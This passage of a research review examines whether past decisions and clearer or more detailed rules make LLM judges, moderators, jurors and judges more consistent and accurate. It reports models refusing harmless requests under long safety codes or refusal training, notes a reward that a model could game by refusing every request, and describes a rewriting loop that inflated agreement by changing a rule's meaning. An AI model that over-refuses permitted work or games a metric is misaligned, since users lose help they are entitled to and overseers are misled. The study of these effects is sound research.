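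The 14.7% is also a rare measurement of repeatability with precedents. It means DeepSeek gave the same answer on about 85% of repeated borderline requests. There is no matching figure without precedents, so we can't tell whether the past cases made DeepSeek's answers more repeatable.

Past cases may have helped DeepSeek on requests where the rules settled the answer, even though a quarter of the stored labels were wrong. On 44 such requests, its accuracy was 89.4% without past cases and 94.7% with them. The difference is only seven of 132 decisions, so this is weak evidence. With re-decided labels, accuracy was between 94.7% and 97.0%.

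### Consistency with a wrong record

In the Steam example, wrong precedents made DeepSeek's decisions more repeatable. Without past cases, it approved once and denied five times, so 10 of the 15 possible pairs of runs agreed. When shown three wrong approvals, it approved all six times, so all 15 pairs agreed. When shown three correct denials, it denied all six times.

The full experiment allows a similar comparison. If a model approves a share a of all decisions, two runs on the same request disagree at most

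2a(1 − a)

of the time on average. In the cell where approvable cases carried DENY labels, a was 5.6%, so two runs disagreed on no more than 10.6% of requests. No other approval rate in the table guarantees anything near that level of repeatability, and in this cell all three recorded decisions were wrong. A company that measured only repeatability would have been pleased with it.

Binding precedents give even less protection against changed labels. Suppose someone reverses every label in Chen and Zhang's procedure and the judge's marks stay the same. With two possible decisions, the majority reverses, and so does the decision of the closest case, which settles ties and empty selections. Every final decision would therefore reverse, a label effect of 100 points. The judge could reduce the effect only by marking the cases differently after seeing the reversed decisions, because the formula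 keeps doubts about the record out of the final decision, along with a moderator's personal standards.

Errors can spread further if a system stores its new decisions as precedents for later ones. Yao's store didn't grow in this way. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, however, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that could add their finished tasks to memory and retrieve them as examples. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, now a very old model. The agent that answered questions about medical records was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed memory, 13.0% when it stored everything, and 38.9% when it stored only answers that matched the known correct ones. A driving agent's success rates followed the same order, at 40.5%, 32.5% and 50.9%.

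Letting a language model decide what to store was less dependable. It raised the medical agent's accuracy to 31.4%, but the driving agent's success rate was 37.0%, lower than with the fixed memory. The agents followed their records most closely when the old task resembled the new one, and Yao also found the largest label effect when the cases were similar. An early mistake would therefore do the most damage in later tasks that closely resemble it.

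Past decisions can mislead even when they are all correct. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found across 13 open-weight models that correctly approving an exceptional item made a model more likely to approve a similar item that the rules still forbade. Re-deciding the earlier case wouldn't prevent this error, because the original decision was correct.

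### How far the refund results carry over

Refund policies have numerical criteria, such as 14 days and two hours, and an annotator can often say what they require. A model has less specific guidance when it applies a rule against rudeness or judges a moral dilemma. Recorded decisions might therefore matter more in content moderation than they did here, but Yao didn't test that.

The precedents were also more uniform than those a search would normally return. In the main experiment, all three were near-copies with the same label. Three precedents with the same wrong label make a severe test, and the 18.3-point effect from randomly reversed labels is probably closer to what an ordinary archive with many errors would produce. The random-reversal test still used invented policies and a store made up largely of near-copies, and nobody has yet measured the label effect on a natural stream of requests.

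The annotators judged the requests without seeing past cases, so there is no human label effect to compare with the models'. The closest human evidence comes from experiments that give judges legal precedents.

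## Jurors, judges and models given legal precedents

Jurors in American civil trials often have to decide how much money someone should receive for pain, and they may also set an extra payment to punish the company responsible. The judge typically tells them that no exact standard exists, so similar injuries can lead to very different awards. Some judges and scholars have proposed telling jurors what earlier juries awarded in comparable cases. Critics reply that if the past awards were arbitrary, the new ones would be more alike but just as arbitrary. Wrong labels in the refund experiments raise the same worry.

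*The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering* (Bavli and Mozer, 2019) reports two online experiments that tested the proposal with almost 8,000 American adults. Each participant read a short description of a case and decided on an award alone. In one case, a carmaker had hidden an airbag defect and a driver suffered brain damage, and participants set punitive damages. In the other, a company had dumped waste into a river and a young mother was dying of cancer, and participants set an award for her pain and suffering.

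A control group saw only the case and the judge's instructions. The other participants also saw what juries had awarded in similar cases, given as a list of five amounts, a range or an average. The judge told them they could use or ignore this information, so the precedents were non-binding. The precedents also gave unusually little information. Participants saw the amounts but nothing about the cases behind them, so they had to trust that the cases were similar.

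Bavli and Mozer made up the past awards from the answers of 400 people in a pilot study. Some lists centred on the pilot's median award, while others were deliberately too low, as if a court had picked the wrong cases for comparison. These are the lists for pain and suffering:

| Past awards | Closely grouped | Widely scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on the pilot median | $1.12m, $2m, $2m, $3m, $4.7m | $200k, $500k, $2m, $10m, $15m |
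| Too low | $560k, $1m, $1m, $1.5m, $2.35m | $100k, $250k, $1m, $5m, $7.5m |

For punitive damages, the low lists centred on $100,000, a tenth of the pilot median. The second experiment used narrower lists, and some were about three times too high.

### What past awards did to the spread and the average

Bavli and Mozer measured spread as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the awards. In the second experiment, past awards narrowed this gap in every condition. In the first, the result depended on how scattered the past awards were. The middle half of the punitive awards ran from $100,000 to $3 million in the control group, which had no guidance. The scattered list centred on the pilot median ran from $10,000 to $10 million, and people who saw past awards with that much scatter gave awards that varied more than the control group's. The gap was narrower with closely grouped past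 awards than with scattered ones, by $4.4 million for punitive damages and $8 million for pain and suffering.

The jurors became more consistent only when the precedents were fairly consistent themselves. The same is true of binding precedents in content moderation. If the retrieved cases split 8 to 7, judges who each pick one at random to follow will show almost no agreement beyond chance.

When people saw past awards centred on the pilot median, the median award did not change, staying at $1 million for punitive damages. The average award stayed the same or fell, mainly because fewer people chose very large sums. In the first experiment, 5.2% of the control group set punitive damages of $50 million or more, compared with 0.9% of those who saw past awards. For pain and suffering, the share who awarded $100 million or more fell from 4.1% to 1.3%. When the past awards were too low or too high,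 new awards shifted in the same direction.

### Error as squared bias plus variance

Past awards can therefore do good and harm at once, by bringing jurors closer together and by moving all of them away from the right amount. Statisticians have a standard way to put both effects on one scale. Let c be the correct award and X the award that a randomly chosen juror gives. The average squared error is

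E[(X − c)²] = (E[X] − c)² + Var(X).

The total error is the squared bias plus the variance. The bias is how far the average award is from the correct one, and the variance measures how widely the awards scatter around their average. Past awards reduce the total error only if they lower the variance by more than they raise the squared bias.

Bavli and Mozer illustrate this with an example in which the correct award is $100,000. One set of juries awards $0, $50,000, $150,000 and $200,000. The average award is correct, so the bias is zero, but the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about $79,000. Another set awards $90,000, $93,000, $97,000 and $100,000. These awards are $5,000 too low on average, but their typical error is only about $6,300.

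By this measure, past awards reduced the error in every condition of the first experiment, including those where the listed awards were much too low. Error also fell in every condition of the second experiment, though two of the reductions were not statistically significant. Bavli and Mozer conclude that the benefit of less scatter easily outweighs any distortion.

To be cautious, Bavli and Mozer treated the control group's median as the correct award, so past awards could add bias but never reduce it. In moderation studies, by contrast, the target is usually what the moderators decided, and precedents give the judge information about those decisions that would otherwise be missing.

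### Why enormous awards dominate the result

Squared error gives a lot of weight to extreme answers. In the punitive damages case, the control group's average squared error was 146 trillion (in squared dollars), which corresponds to a typical error of about $12 million when the correct award was $1 million. Bavli and Mozer had already reduced every award above $50 million to $50 million. Even so, we calculate that the 13 of 249 people who had awarded $50 million or more account for about 85% of the error.

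Bias hardly matters when errors are this large. If every participant had awarded the driver nothing, the average squared error would have been (1 million)², or 1 trillion, less than a hundredth of the control group's. By this measure, telling participants to award nothing would have greatly improved accuracy. It would still have improved accuracy in a second analysis, in which Bavli and Mozer capped punitive awards at $5 million. A quarter of the control group awarded at least $3 million and another quarter at most $100,000, and these two groups alone bring the average squared error to at least 1.2 trillion.

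The finding that even badly chosen past awards improve accuracy is therefore mostly evidence that they discourage enormous awards. Somewhat reassuringly, the error also fell when Bavli and Mozer used absolute instead of squared differences, which gives extreme awards less weight. But judges in real courts can already reduce extreme awards after the trial.

The decomposition also applies to decisions between two options, where the balance is quite different. Suppose a comment should come down, and write 1 for "remove" and 0 for "keep". If a share a of moderators would remove it, then

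1 − a = (1 − a)² + a(1 − a).

The left side is the share of wrong decisions, and the right side is again squared bias plus variance. Two independent moderators disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), which is twice the variance. If a misleading precedent lowers a from 50% to 10%, disagreement falls from 50% to 18%, but the share of wrong decisions rises from 50% to 90%.

With two options, the variance can't exceed 0.25, while the squared bias can reach 1. Every "keep" counts the same, so there are no extreme answers for precedents to remove. A platform that relied on Bavli and Mozer's result and accepted some bias in exchange for more agreement could make many more wrong decisions. Toxicity ratings from 1 to 5 fall in between, since a rating can be off by more than one step but never by more than four.

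### Other experiments with jurors

Bavli and Mozer summarise an earlier experiment, from 1997, that also found a reduction in spread. Saks and colleagues gave mock jurors examples of past awards, a range, or an average with a range. All three made awards for pain and suffering less variable and changed their size little or not at all. A cap on awards worked poorly and sometimes made them larger and more variable. The researchers had used pilot studies to choose past awards that suited the case.

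Jurors' awards may become more consistent even without past cases, though. *Guiding Jurors' Damage Award Decisions* (Hans, Reed and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments, with a little over 1,000 people in total, in which the injured person's own lawyer suggested how to value a concussion. When the suggestion included numbers, awards for severe injuries varied less in all three experiments. The awards didn't match the severity of the injury any better, but they already matched it well without help.

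Jurors also agreed more closely when one side's lawyer gave them a figure, even though that figure was not a precedent. Bavli and Mozer's lists of past awards, which left out the facts of the cases, may have worked in the same way, by giving people a number to start from. Bavli and Mozer could have tested this by showing another group the same five amounts without describing them as past awards. Precedents that include the facts of the case might do more, because a juror could then notice, for example, that the earlier victim had suffered less.

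The variation that precedents are supposed to reduce is hard to trace to jurors' backgrounds or attitudes. Diamond, Saks and Landsman (1998), in *Juror Judgments about Liability and Damages*, showed 1,042 adults from the Chicago area versions of a filmed trial about a toxic building material. Of these mock jurors, 51% sided with the worker who had sued. Ten background characteristics, including age, sex, race, income and education, explained only 5.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Their answers to a single question about whether people who sue generally receive too much or too little money explained 6.9%. Choosing jurors with similar backgrounds would therefore do little to make verdicts more alike. This part of the study did not test the effect of past awards.

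### American judges and a war crimes appeal

Professional judges have much more practice using precedents than jurors do. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes because he had supplied an army that committed them. Both sides agreed on the facts. The only question was whether the law required him to have directed his help specifically at the crimes, or whether substantial help to the army was enough.

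The experiment varied two things independently, in a two-by-two design. One was the precedent that the judges received. Some received an earlier tribunal decision that favoured the defendant, and the others received one that went against him. Both precedents were weak. The favourable decision had mentioned specific direction only in passing, without needing to settle the point. The unfavourable one concerned an officer who belonged to the same organisation as the people who committed the crimes, so a lawyer could argue that it didn't apply.

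The defendant's portrayal also varied. He was either an unsympathetic Serb or a sympathetic Croat, with a different biography and attitude but the same conduct. These differences should not matter legally, and law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed expected the precedent to have the larger effect. But the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the share who upheld the conviction was 45 percentage points higher for the unsympathetic defendant.

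Law students behaved differently from the judges. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 of the federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students' decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy. The students also differed from the judges in how they read the documents and in the kinds of reasons they gave.

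With about 16 judges on each side, conviction rates would have to differ by roughly 33 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a precedent that changed one decision in five could easily have gone undetected. But the small sample doesn't so easily explain the contrast with the students, because Spamann and Klöhn tested that contrast directly and strongly rejected the idea that the two groups were the same.

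### Chinese judges and a stronger precedent

Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, repeated the experiment with 48 judges from Zhejiang province. China's highest court forbids judges from citing ordinary past decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most Chinese judges say in surveys that such decisions play little part in their work.

Liu and colleagues used the two weak precedents and added a strong one, the tribunal's real decision on appeal in this case, which had overturned the conviction. They changed the names and moved the defendant to another army in the same war, but left his conduct unchanged. A judge who followed this precedent would have to acquit. The table shows how many judges upheld the conviction.

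| Precedent | Unsympathetic defendant | Sympathetic defendant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, against the defendant | 9 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 86% |
| Weak, for the defendant | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 82% |
| Strong, for the defendant | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 40% |

The two weak precedents led to almost the same decisions, as they had in the United States. The Chinese and American results are therefore compatible, and a nearly identical past case may influence judges when a loosely related one does not. Yao found that a language model also followed recorded decisions much more when the past cases were near-copies of the new one.

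But only ten judges saw the strong precedent. The 46-point difference between the strong precedent and the weak unfavourable one is statistically significant (p = 0.015), but a rough 95% interval runs from 11 to 71 points. If one of the six judges who overturned the conviction had upheld it, the p-value would have been about 0.07. The breakdown by defendant is even less certain. The judges seem to have used the strong precedent mainly to acquit the defendant they liked, but only four judges saw that precedent with one defendant and six with the other.

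The judges wrote the kind of reasons their legal systems expect, but these were a poor guide to what had influenced them. Only 14 of the 48 Chinese judges mentioned the precedent, yet decisions varied with the precedent about as much among the other 34. The American judges generally cited theirs and often claimed to follow it, although it had no detectable effect on their decisions.

### The larger experiments

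The Chinese experiment was part of a larger project, reported in *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021). In that project, 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States decided the same kind of appeal and also chose a prison sentence. Each judge received one of three precedents, including one that strongly favoured the defendant. Across all countries, the effect of precedent was barely detectable. The researchers estimate that it was smaller than the effects of the defendant's irrelevant traits and of an arbitrary suggested sentence, and they rule out that it was much larger. Judges from common-law countries, where precedents are officially binding, used the documents no differently from judges elsewhere.

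This makes the 46-point effect from China look like an overestimate. In a very small sample, only a large observed effect can be statistically significant, so significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. Liu and colleagues had expected the strong precedent to change nearly every decision, but it fell well short of that even in their data. Chinese judges could still differ from the rest, but ten decisions are too few to establish that.

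The sympathy effect also seems less general than it did in 2016. In Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2022), 61 federal judges decided a car accident case. There was at best weak evidence that the applicable law influenced them, and no sign of a sympathy effect. The type of case may matter, because a driver in an accident probably arouses weaker feelings than a general convicted of aiding another army's war crimes.

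Precedents have had more effect in shorter tasks. Liu and colleagues describe a survey in which Benjamin Chen and Li Zhiyu gave Chinese judges a three-sentence description of a criminal case and asked whether a leniency provision applied. Mentioning another court's decision changed the judges' answers on the provision, but not the sentences they recommended. In the war crimes appeal, the judges also had to read two briefs, a statement of facts, a statute and a long trial judgment. The Chinese judges in that experiment spent an average of 21.5 minutes on the material, only 2.9 of them on the precedent. A past decision may have less influence when judges have many other documents to read.

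### When a precedent increases disagreement

These experiments measure whether a precedent changes decisions, which it can do without making judges more consistent. Among the Chinese judges, 32 of the 38 given weak precedents upheld the conviction. Two judges drawn at random from a population with that rate would agree 73% of the time. Of the judges given the strong precedent, 40% upheld the conviction, and at that rate two judges would agree 52% of the time.

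The strong precedent went against most judges' inclination, and about half of them followed it. If nearly all had followed it, agreement would have been high again. A precedent therefore increases agreement if it supports the more common view or if almost all judges follow it, but it can reduce agreement if only some do. The formula in case law grounding avoids part of this problem by requiring judges to follow a precedent that applies, but they can still disagree about whether it does.

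None of the war crimes experiments can show whether precedent made judges more accurate, because there is no agreed correct decision. The real tribunal acquitted the general on appeal but rejected the legal reasoning behind that acquittal in a later case, so a judge could defend either decision.

### GPT-4o as an appeal judge

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and varied the precedent and the defendant as in the American experiment. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The law students had shown the same pattern, while the federal judges had shown the opposite. Posner and Saran also tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

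They call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who decides by the legal materials alone. It is good that the defendant's nationality made no difference, but both precedents were weak, and an experienced lawyer might have found good reasons not to follow either. A model that follows weak and strong precedents alike is predictable, but it would also follow a past case that doesn't fit.

A more practical difference is that the precedent was too long for the judges to read in full within the hour, while a language model processes its entire prompt. Both briefs also argued about the precedent at length, which made its importance obvious. GPT-4o's apparent respect for precedent may partly reflect more thorough reading. An experiment could test this by giving judges only the facts and a one-page summary of the precedent.

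### Lower variability in models than in people

Posner described a further experiment, on which state's or country's law should govern a dispute, in a lecture summarised in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law. The AI models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and without error. In six other experiments, with about 50,000 decisions in total, Katz and colleagues compared three models from 2025 with laypeople and professionals, and they too found that the models' decisions varied less than people's.

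The models in the choice-of-law experiment were consistent because they applied the rules correctly, so models can be consistent without precedents. This leaves less room for precedents to improve consistency, at least where the rules settle the answer.

Comparing thirty people's decisions on a case with one model's decisions over thirty runs can mislead, because the model's runs show only repeatability, not agreement between different decision-makers. Repeatability still benefits a company that uses a single model for every case, since users with identical cases receive identical decisions.

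However, when the variance in a model's answers is close to zero, almost all its remaining error is bias, which asking it again doesn't reduce. Suppose five people each have a 70% chance of deciding a case correctly and make independent errors. Their majority vote is right 84% of the time. If a model is right on 70% of cases and always repeats its answers, the majority of five runs is still right on only 70%. Useful precedents could help such a model more than a vote would, because they can change the answer that all five runs share.

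### How a model can follow one precedent and ignore most others

Katz and colleagues also found that precedents had little effect on the models, while Posner and Saran found that a precedent had a large effect on GPT-4o. The studies used different models and cases, which may be enough to explain the contrast. But both results could hold even for the same model, because models vary so little.

Imagine that every case has a strength x, which is positive if the facts and rules favour the defendant and negative if they don't. A favourable precedent adds an amount d and an unfavourable one subtracts it. The judge's mood, attention or random word choice adds some noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the defendant wins if the total is above zero. The effect of switching from the unfavourable to the favourable precedent is then

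Φ((x + d)/σ) − Φ((x − d)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table gives this effect when precedents have the same weight for everyone (d = 0.5), but people are much noisier (σ = 2) than the model (σ = 0.2).

| Case | Effect on people | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Close call (x = 0) | 20 points | 99 points |
| Fairly clear (x = 1.5) | 15 points | 0 points |
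| Average of one close and five clear cases | 16 points | 16 points |

In the close case, the precedent determines the model's answer, while noise in people's decisions hides most of its effect on them. In the clear cases, the precedent never changes the model's answer but still sways some people who were wavering. The model would therefore appear far more responsive to precedent than people in an experiment with a single close case, but unresponsive in one with six clear cases.

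The numbers are invented, and they assume that precedents carry equal weight for people and models. The federal judges' results give some reason to doubt that assumption. But the war crimes appeal was evidently close enough for a precedent to change GPT-4o's decision. The same reasoning fits Yao's finding that labels had little effect on most clear requests. It also explains why a model that always gives the same answer may still be easy to sway. At x = 0.45, the model in this example would side with the defendant about 99% of the time without a precedent, and an unfavourable precedent would reduce that to 40%.

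To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to test the same model on many cases of varying difficulty, first recording its decisions without any precedent. The average effect over a handful of cases depends too much on which cases they choose.

### Applying the legal results to moderation and moral judgement

The contrast between students and judges matters for moderation research because its experiments often use people who aren't moderators. The annotators in Chen and Zhang's 2023 study were crowd workers, who had no settled way of applying a forum's rules. If they are like the law students, they may follow precedents more readily than experienced moderators with firm views. The gains from showing past cases to annotators could therefore be smaller among a forum's own moderators, so the effect needs to be tested on them.

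The legal experiments provide little evidence about binding precedents in Chen and Zhang's sense, because every judge and juror could ignore the precedent, even if courts would call it binding, and many of the judges apparently did. The weak effect of precedent on judges gives some support to Chen and Zhang's view that people who only read past cases will often keep deciding by their own standards. This effect doesn't show that a formula would have led to better decisions, and with a weak precedent, a formula could easily have led to worse ones.

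Moderators also see something between what the jurors and the judges saw. The jurors saw five amounts without facts, while the judges saw one long decision with its facts and reasons. A typical moderation precedent includes the facts, in the form of the old comment, and a one-word outcome, but no reasons. A moderator therefore can't tell whether a similar comment was removed for its insult or for its sarcasm. The judges could look up why the tribunal had ruled as it did, even if they spent only three minutes on it. A useful experiment would test whether adding a sentence of explanation to each past case makes moderators follow it more closely or helps them see when it doesn't apply.

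Formalism is harder to recommend for moral judgement than for law. In the war crimes appeal, everyone could agree that the defendant's attitude was legally irrelevant. In a family quarrel on r/AmItheAsshole, the verdict often depends on whether someone showed remorse or acted out of spite. A model that ignored such details and followed the closest past case would be impartial, but it would often miss what the forum's users care about. To run a similar test on moral dilemmas, researchers would first need to ask the community which details should count, and then vary those details separately from the precedents.

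## Whether better or more detailed rules do as well

Precedents may have beaten rules in these experiments because the rules were weak. Chen and Zhang used the guidelines that communities publish for their users, which are often short and general. On toxicity, the past ratings also contained information that the rules lacked. If better rules would make judges just as consistent as precedents do, a community wouldn't need to maintain an archive of cases. Rules could be made clearer or more detailed, and the evidence for these two changes is quite different.

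### How much judges disagree about a rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tries to make rules clearer without using precedents. It rewords 56 principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models as rules, such as "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity". A judge reads one rule and one exchange between a user and a chatbot, then decides whether the chatbot's reply complies. The 5,000 test exchanges come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

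They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the judges answers "yes" on an exchange, the entropy is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97. Unlike kappa, entropy doesn't correct for chance, so a rule that every reply obviously satisfies gets a perfect 0.

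The first panel consisted of five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, all now old. For 20 of the 56 rules, the panel was divided on more than half of the exchanges. The rule that divided it most often, on 94% of exchanges, required a reply to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. This is unsurprising, because the rule leaves it unclear whether a reply that doesn't mention equality, such as a pancake recipe, breaks the rule.

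### Rewriting the ambiguous rules

To rewrite rules, the researchers used a different panel, consisting of one Qwen model given 12 different instructions for reading a rule. They adapted the instructions from principles that American courts use to interpret statutes. Under the "narrow" instruction, for example, the model applies the plain meaning of the words without speculating about their purpose. Under the "broad" one, it interprets the rule according to what a reasonable designer would have wanted to achieve.

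The simpler of their two methods rewrites the rule in rounds. In each round, a smaller model reads the rule and three exchanges that divided the panel, then proposes ten rewrites. The panel applies each rewrite to other divisive exchanges, on which at least 4 of the 12 readings had differed from the rest. The rewrite with the lowest average entropy replaces the rule for the next round. The process ends after ten rounds, or earlier if a round lowers average entropy by less than 0.01.

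The other method trains the smaller model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns from a numerical reward. The reward for a rewrite is

0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the old wording.

The second term discourages the model from replacing the rule with an easier one.

Seven people checked whether the rewrites had substantially changed the meaning. For the simple loop, a majority thought the meaning was preserved in only one of five rules. The loop had turned the rule about long-term risks for humanity into a requirement that every reply include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Judges can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song. When the researchers trained the model on all five rules by reinforcement learning, its rewrites passed the check for every rule.

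For each rule, they selected the rewrite with the lowest entropy among those that had passed. On the 5,000 test exchanges, the original rules had entropies between 0.27 and 0.41, and the selected rewrites between 0.02 and 0.10. For example, a rule that a reply must "discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment" was changed to "must not promote or condone" them, and its entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The smallest possible disagreement, one dissenter among 12 readings, gives an entropy of 0.41, so the panel was divided on at most 7% of exchanges after the change. Before the change, it was divided on at least 26%.

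Much of this improvement probably comes from exchanges that, like the pancake recipe, have nothing to do with torture. A strict reader could say that a recipe fails to oppose torture, but nobody would say that it condones torture. The new wording therefore settles these exchanges, which make up nearly all of a random sample of chatbot conversations. It doesn't help with a violent short story, where people might disagree about what condoning means. Moderators mostly need help with comments of that kind, since users rarely report comments that are plainly unrelated to a rule.

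The 12 readings also came from one model, and they disagreed about different rules than separate models did. The five-model panel disagreed about the torture rule on only 24% of exchanges, one of the lowest figures for any rule. The researchers leave testing the rewriting method with several judge models to future work.

### Telling judges how to read a rule

The researchers also left the rules unchanged and gave all five models the same instruction for interpreting them. They tested each of the 12 instructions on the five rules that had divided the models most. The instruction that worked best on average was to assume that every word in the rule adds something to its meaning.

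| The reply must ... | No instruction | "Every word adds meaning" | Best instruction for that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

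These gains in agreement between different models came without precedents, but they are smaller than the gains from rewriting. At an entropy of 0.55, five judges must still disagree on at least 57% of exchanges. The best instruction also varies by rule. Telling the models not to apply a rule to matters it doesn't cover lowered entropy from 0.59 to 0.41 for the rule about assumptions, but raised it slightly for the rule about human control.

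Some of the gain may come from a warning that accompanied the instructions. The prompts with an instruction also warned the judge that many rules are ambiguous, but the prompt without one did not. A prompt with only the warning would have shown whether the warning mattered.

### Clearer rules can fix the wrong meaning

He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the outcome a rule's author intended. They had no target outcome, so they couldn't measure accuracy. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, could measure it because people had already rated the material they used. Five recent models from three companies scored news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogues by written guidelines. An editor model then rewrote the clauses on which the five models had disagreed most, without seeing any human ratings.

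On the news summaries, the rewriting raised agreement between the judges from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also works for rating scales. Rewriting the same number of other clauses didn't raise it. But the judges' rank correlation with human experts didn't improve (estimated change −0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two kinds of material, neither measure clearly changed.

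Han and Kim point out that disagreement between judges can show which clause is unclear, but not which meaning people intended. An editor who has to guess may lead every judge to the same wrong reading. They suggest using the original instructions or a small set of human labels to settle the meaning. In a forum, those labels would be past moderation decisions, so the community would still need precedents, but only when writing the rules.

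### Long safety rules against short rules with cases

The other way to improve a rule is to make it more detailed. Jin and colleagues compared a long safety code with a short code plus cases. The long code defines 12 categories of harm, from violent crime to election misinformation, and adds exceptions and instructions on style. The short code contains little more than an instruction to respect social norms and the law. Under both, the model analyses the request before answering or refusing.

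These cases illustrate safe and unsafe behaviour in a category of harm. They aren't precedents in the full sense, because no community or panel decided them, and Jin and colleagues chose them by category rather than by similarity to the new request.

They tested three old open models of small or medium size: two versions of Meta's LLaMA-3, and Deepthought-8B, which writes out its reasoning in steps. The table gives a harmfulness score from 0 to 100 for answers to 313 plainly harmful requests. A higher score means the answers gave more useful help with the requests.

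| | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3-70B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt or extra training | 0.64 | 1.20 | 7.02 |
| Prompt with long code | 2.28 | 0.52 | 1.20 |
| Prompt with short code and cases | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Trained on reasoning from long code | 0.87 | not tested | 2.12 |
| Trained on reasoning from short code and cases | 0.32 | not tested | 0.32 |

The short code with cases did better than the long code in every comparison, as it did when the requests came with a misleading justification, but here the models refused nearly every request anyway. We calculate from the published rates that the three models complied with 15 of 939 requests under the long code and 2 of 939 under the short code with cases. LLaMA-3-8B accounted for eight of the 15, though it had complied with only two requests without any safety prompt.

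The long code also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. Jin and colleagues suspect that it makes a model too sensitive to threatening words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. For harmful requests, they think the listed categories make the model more likely to miss dangers not on the list.

One of the paper's examples suggests a more specific problem. A user asks LLaMA-3-8B which assassination techniques professional hitmen use. Violent crime is the first category in the long code, so the code covers this danger. But under the code, the model should also comply with requests for educational discussion of harmful activities, as long as it gives no instructions for carrying them out. The model classifies the request as breaking no rule and offers an "informative and educational" answer. If the exception caused this mistake, a better-worded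 exception might prevent it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this particular code, used with weak models, than against detailed rules in general.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the cases contributed. Jin and colleagues didn't test the short code without cases, so the advantage could come from brevity alone. In addition, only the long-code prompt included an instruction to cite the relevant policies.

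### Using cases in training

In the lower half of the table, the model saw neither rules nor cases when it answered. Jin and colleagues had used them earlier to produce 500 training examples, each with a harmful request, a piece of reasoning and a final answer. In one version, the model wrote the reasoning after it was shown the detailed rules for that category of harm, and GPT-4o removed the poor examples. In the other, the model wrote reasoning for the same requests after seeing the short code and cases. They then continued the model's training (fine-tuned it) on one set or the other.

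Reasoning from cases again gave lower harmfulness scores, but the models became somewhat too cautious. LLaMA-3-8B agreed to answer 85.2% of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 88.0%, and Deepthought-8B agreed to answer 86.6%, down from 88.8%. Training on the long rules made the models even less helpful. Training on one-sentence refusals without reasoning lowered both models' harmfulness scores to 0, but also made them refuse many harmless requests.

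To reduce these refusals, Jin and colleagues developed CADA, short for case-augmented deliberative alignment. It replaces the fixed examples with reinforcement learning on 500 harmful requests. The model reads a request with the short code and relevant cases, then writes its reasoning and its answer. The reward is

- −1 if it complies,
- 0 if it refuses without giving any reasoning,
- 1 if it refuses and gives some reasoning.

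The training algorithm subtracts the running average of recent rewards, so the model learns from answers that did better or worse than usual. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model is meant to preserve its other abilities. The penalty matters because every training request is harmful, so a model could earn the full reward by refusing every request and giving a reason. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, since Jin and colleagues found that the reasons for correct refusals were generally acceptable.

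| Share of requests answered | LLaMA-3-8B, before | LLaMA-3-8B, CADA | Deepthought-8B, before | Deepthought-8B, CADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, StrongREJECT | 0.6% | 0.2% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, AdvBench | 1.5% | 1.3% | 13.5% | 2.6% |
| Harmful, HEx-PHI | 10.3% | 6.3% | 25.8% | 9.0% |
| Harmless, XSTest | 88.0% | 89.1% | 88.8% | 91.2% |

CADA made both models safer and hardly changed their scores on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. The models also refused slightly fewer harmless requests, about three fewer for LLaMA-3-8B and six fewer for Deepthought-8B. Jin and colleagues compared CADA only with the untrained models and with other training methods that used the same cases, so the results don't show whether the same reinforcement learning would have worked as well with long rules.

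Training the model on a community's cases would also prevent anyone from tracing a refusal to a particular case, and changing a case would require retraining the model.

Jin and colleagues didn't measure agreement or repeatability, and harmful requests that a model should always refuse wouldn't have been a good test of either.

### Current models and long lists of rules

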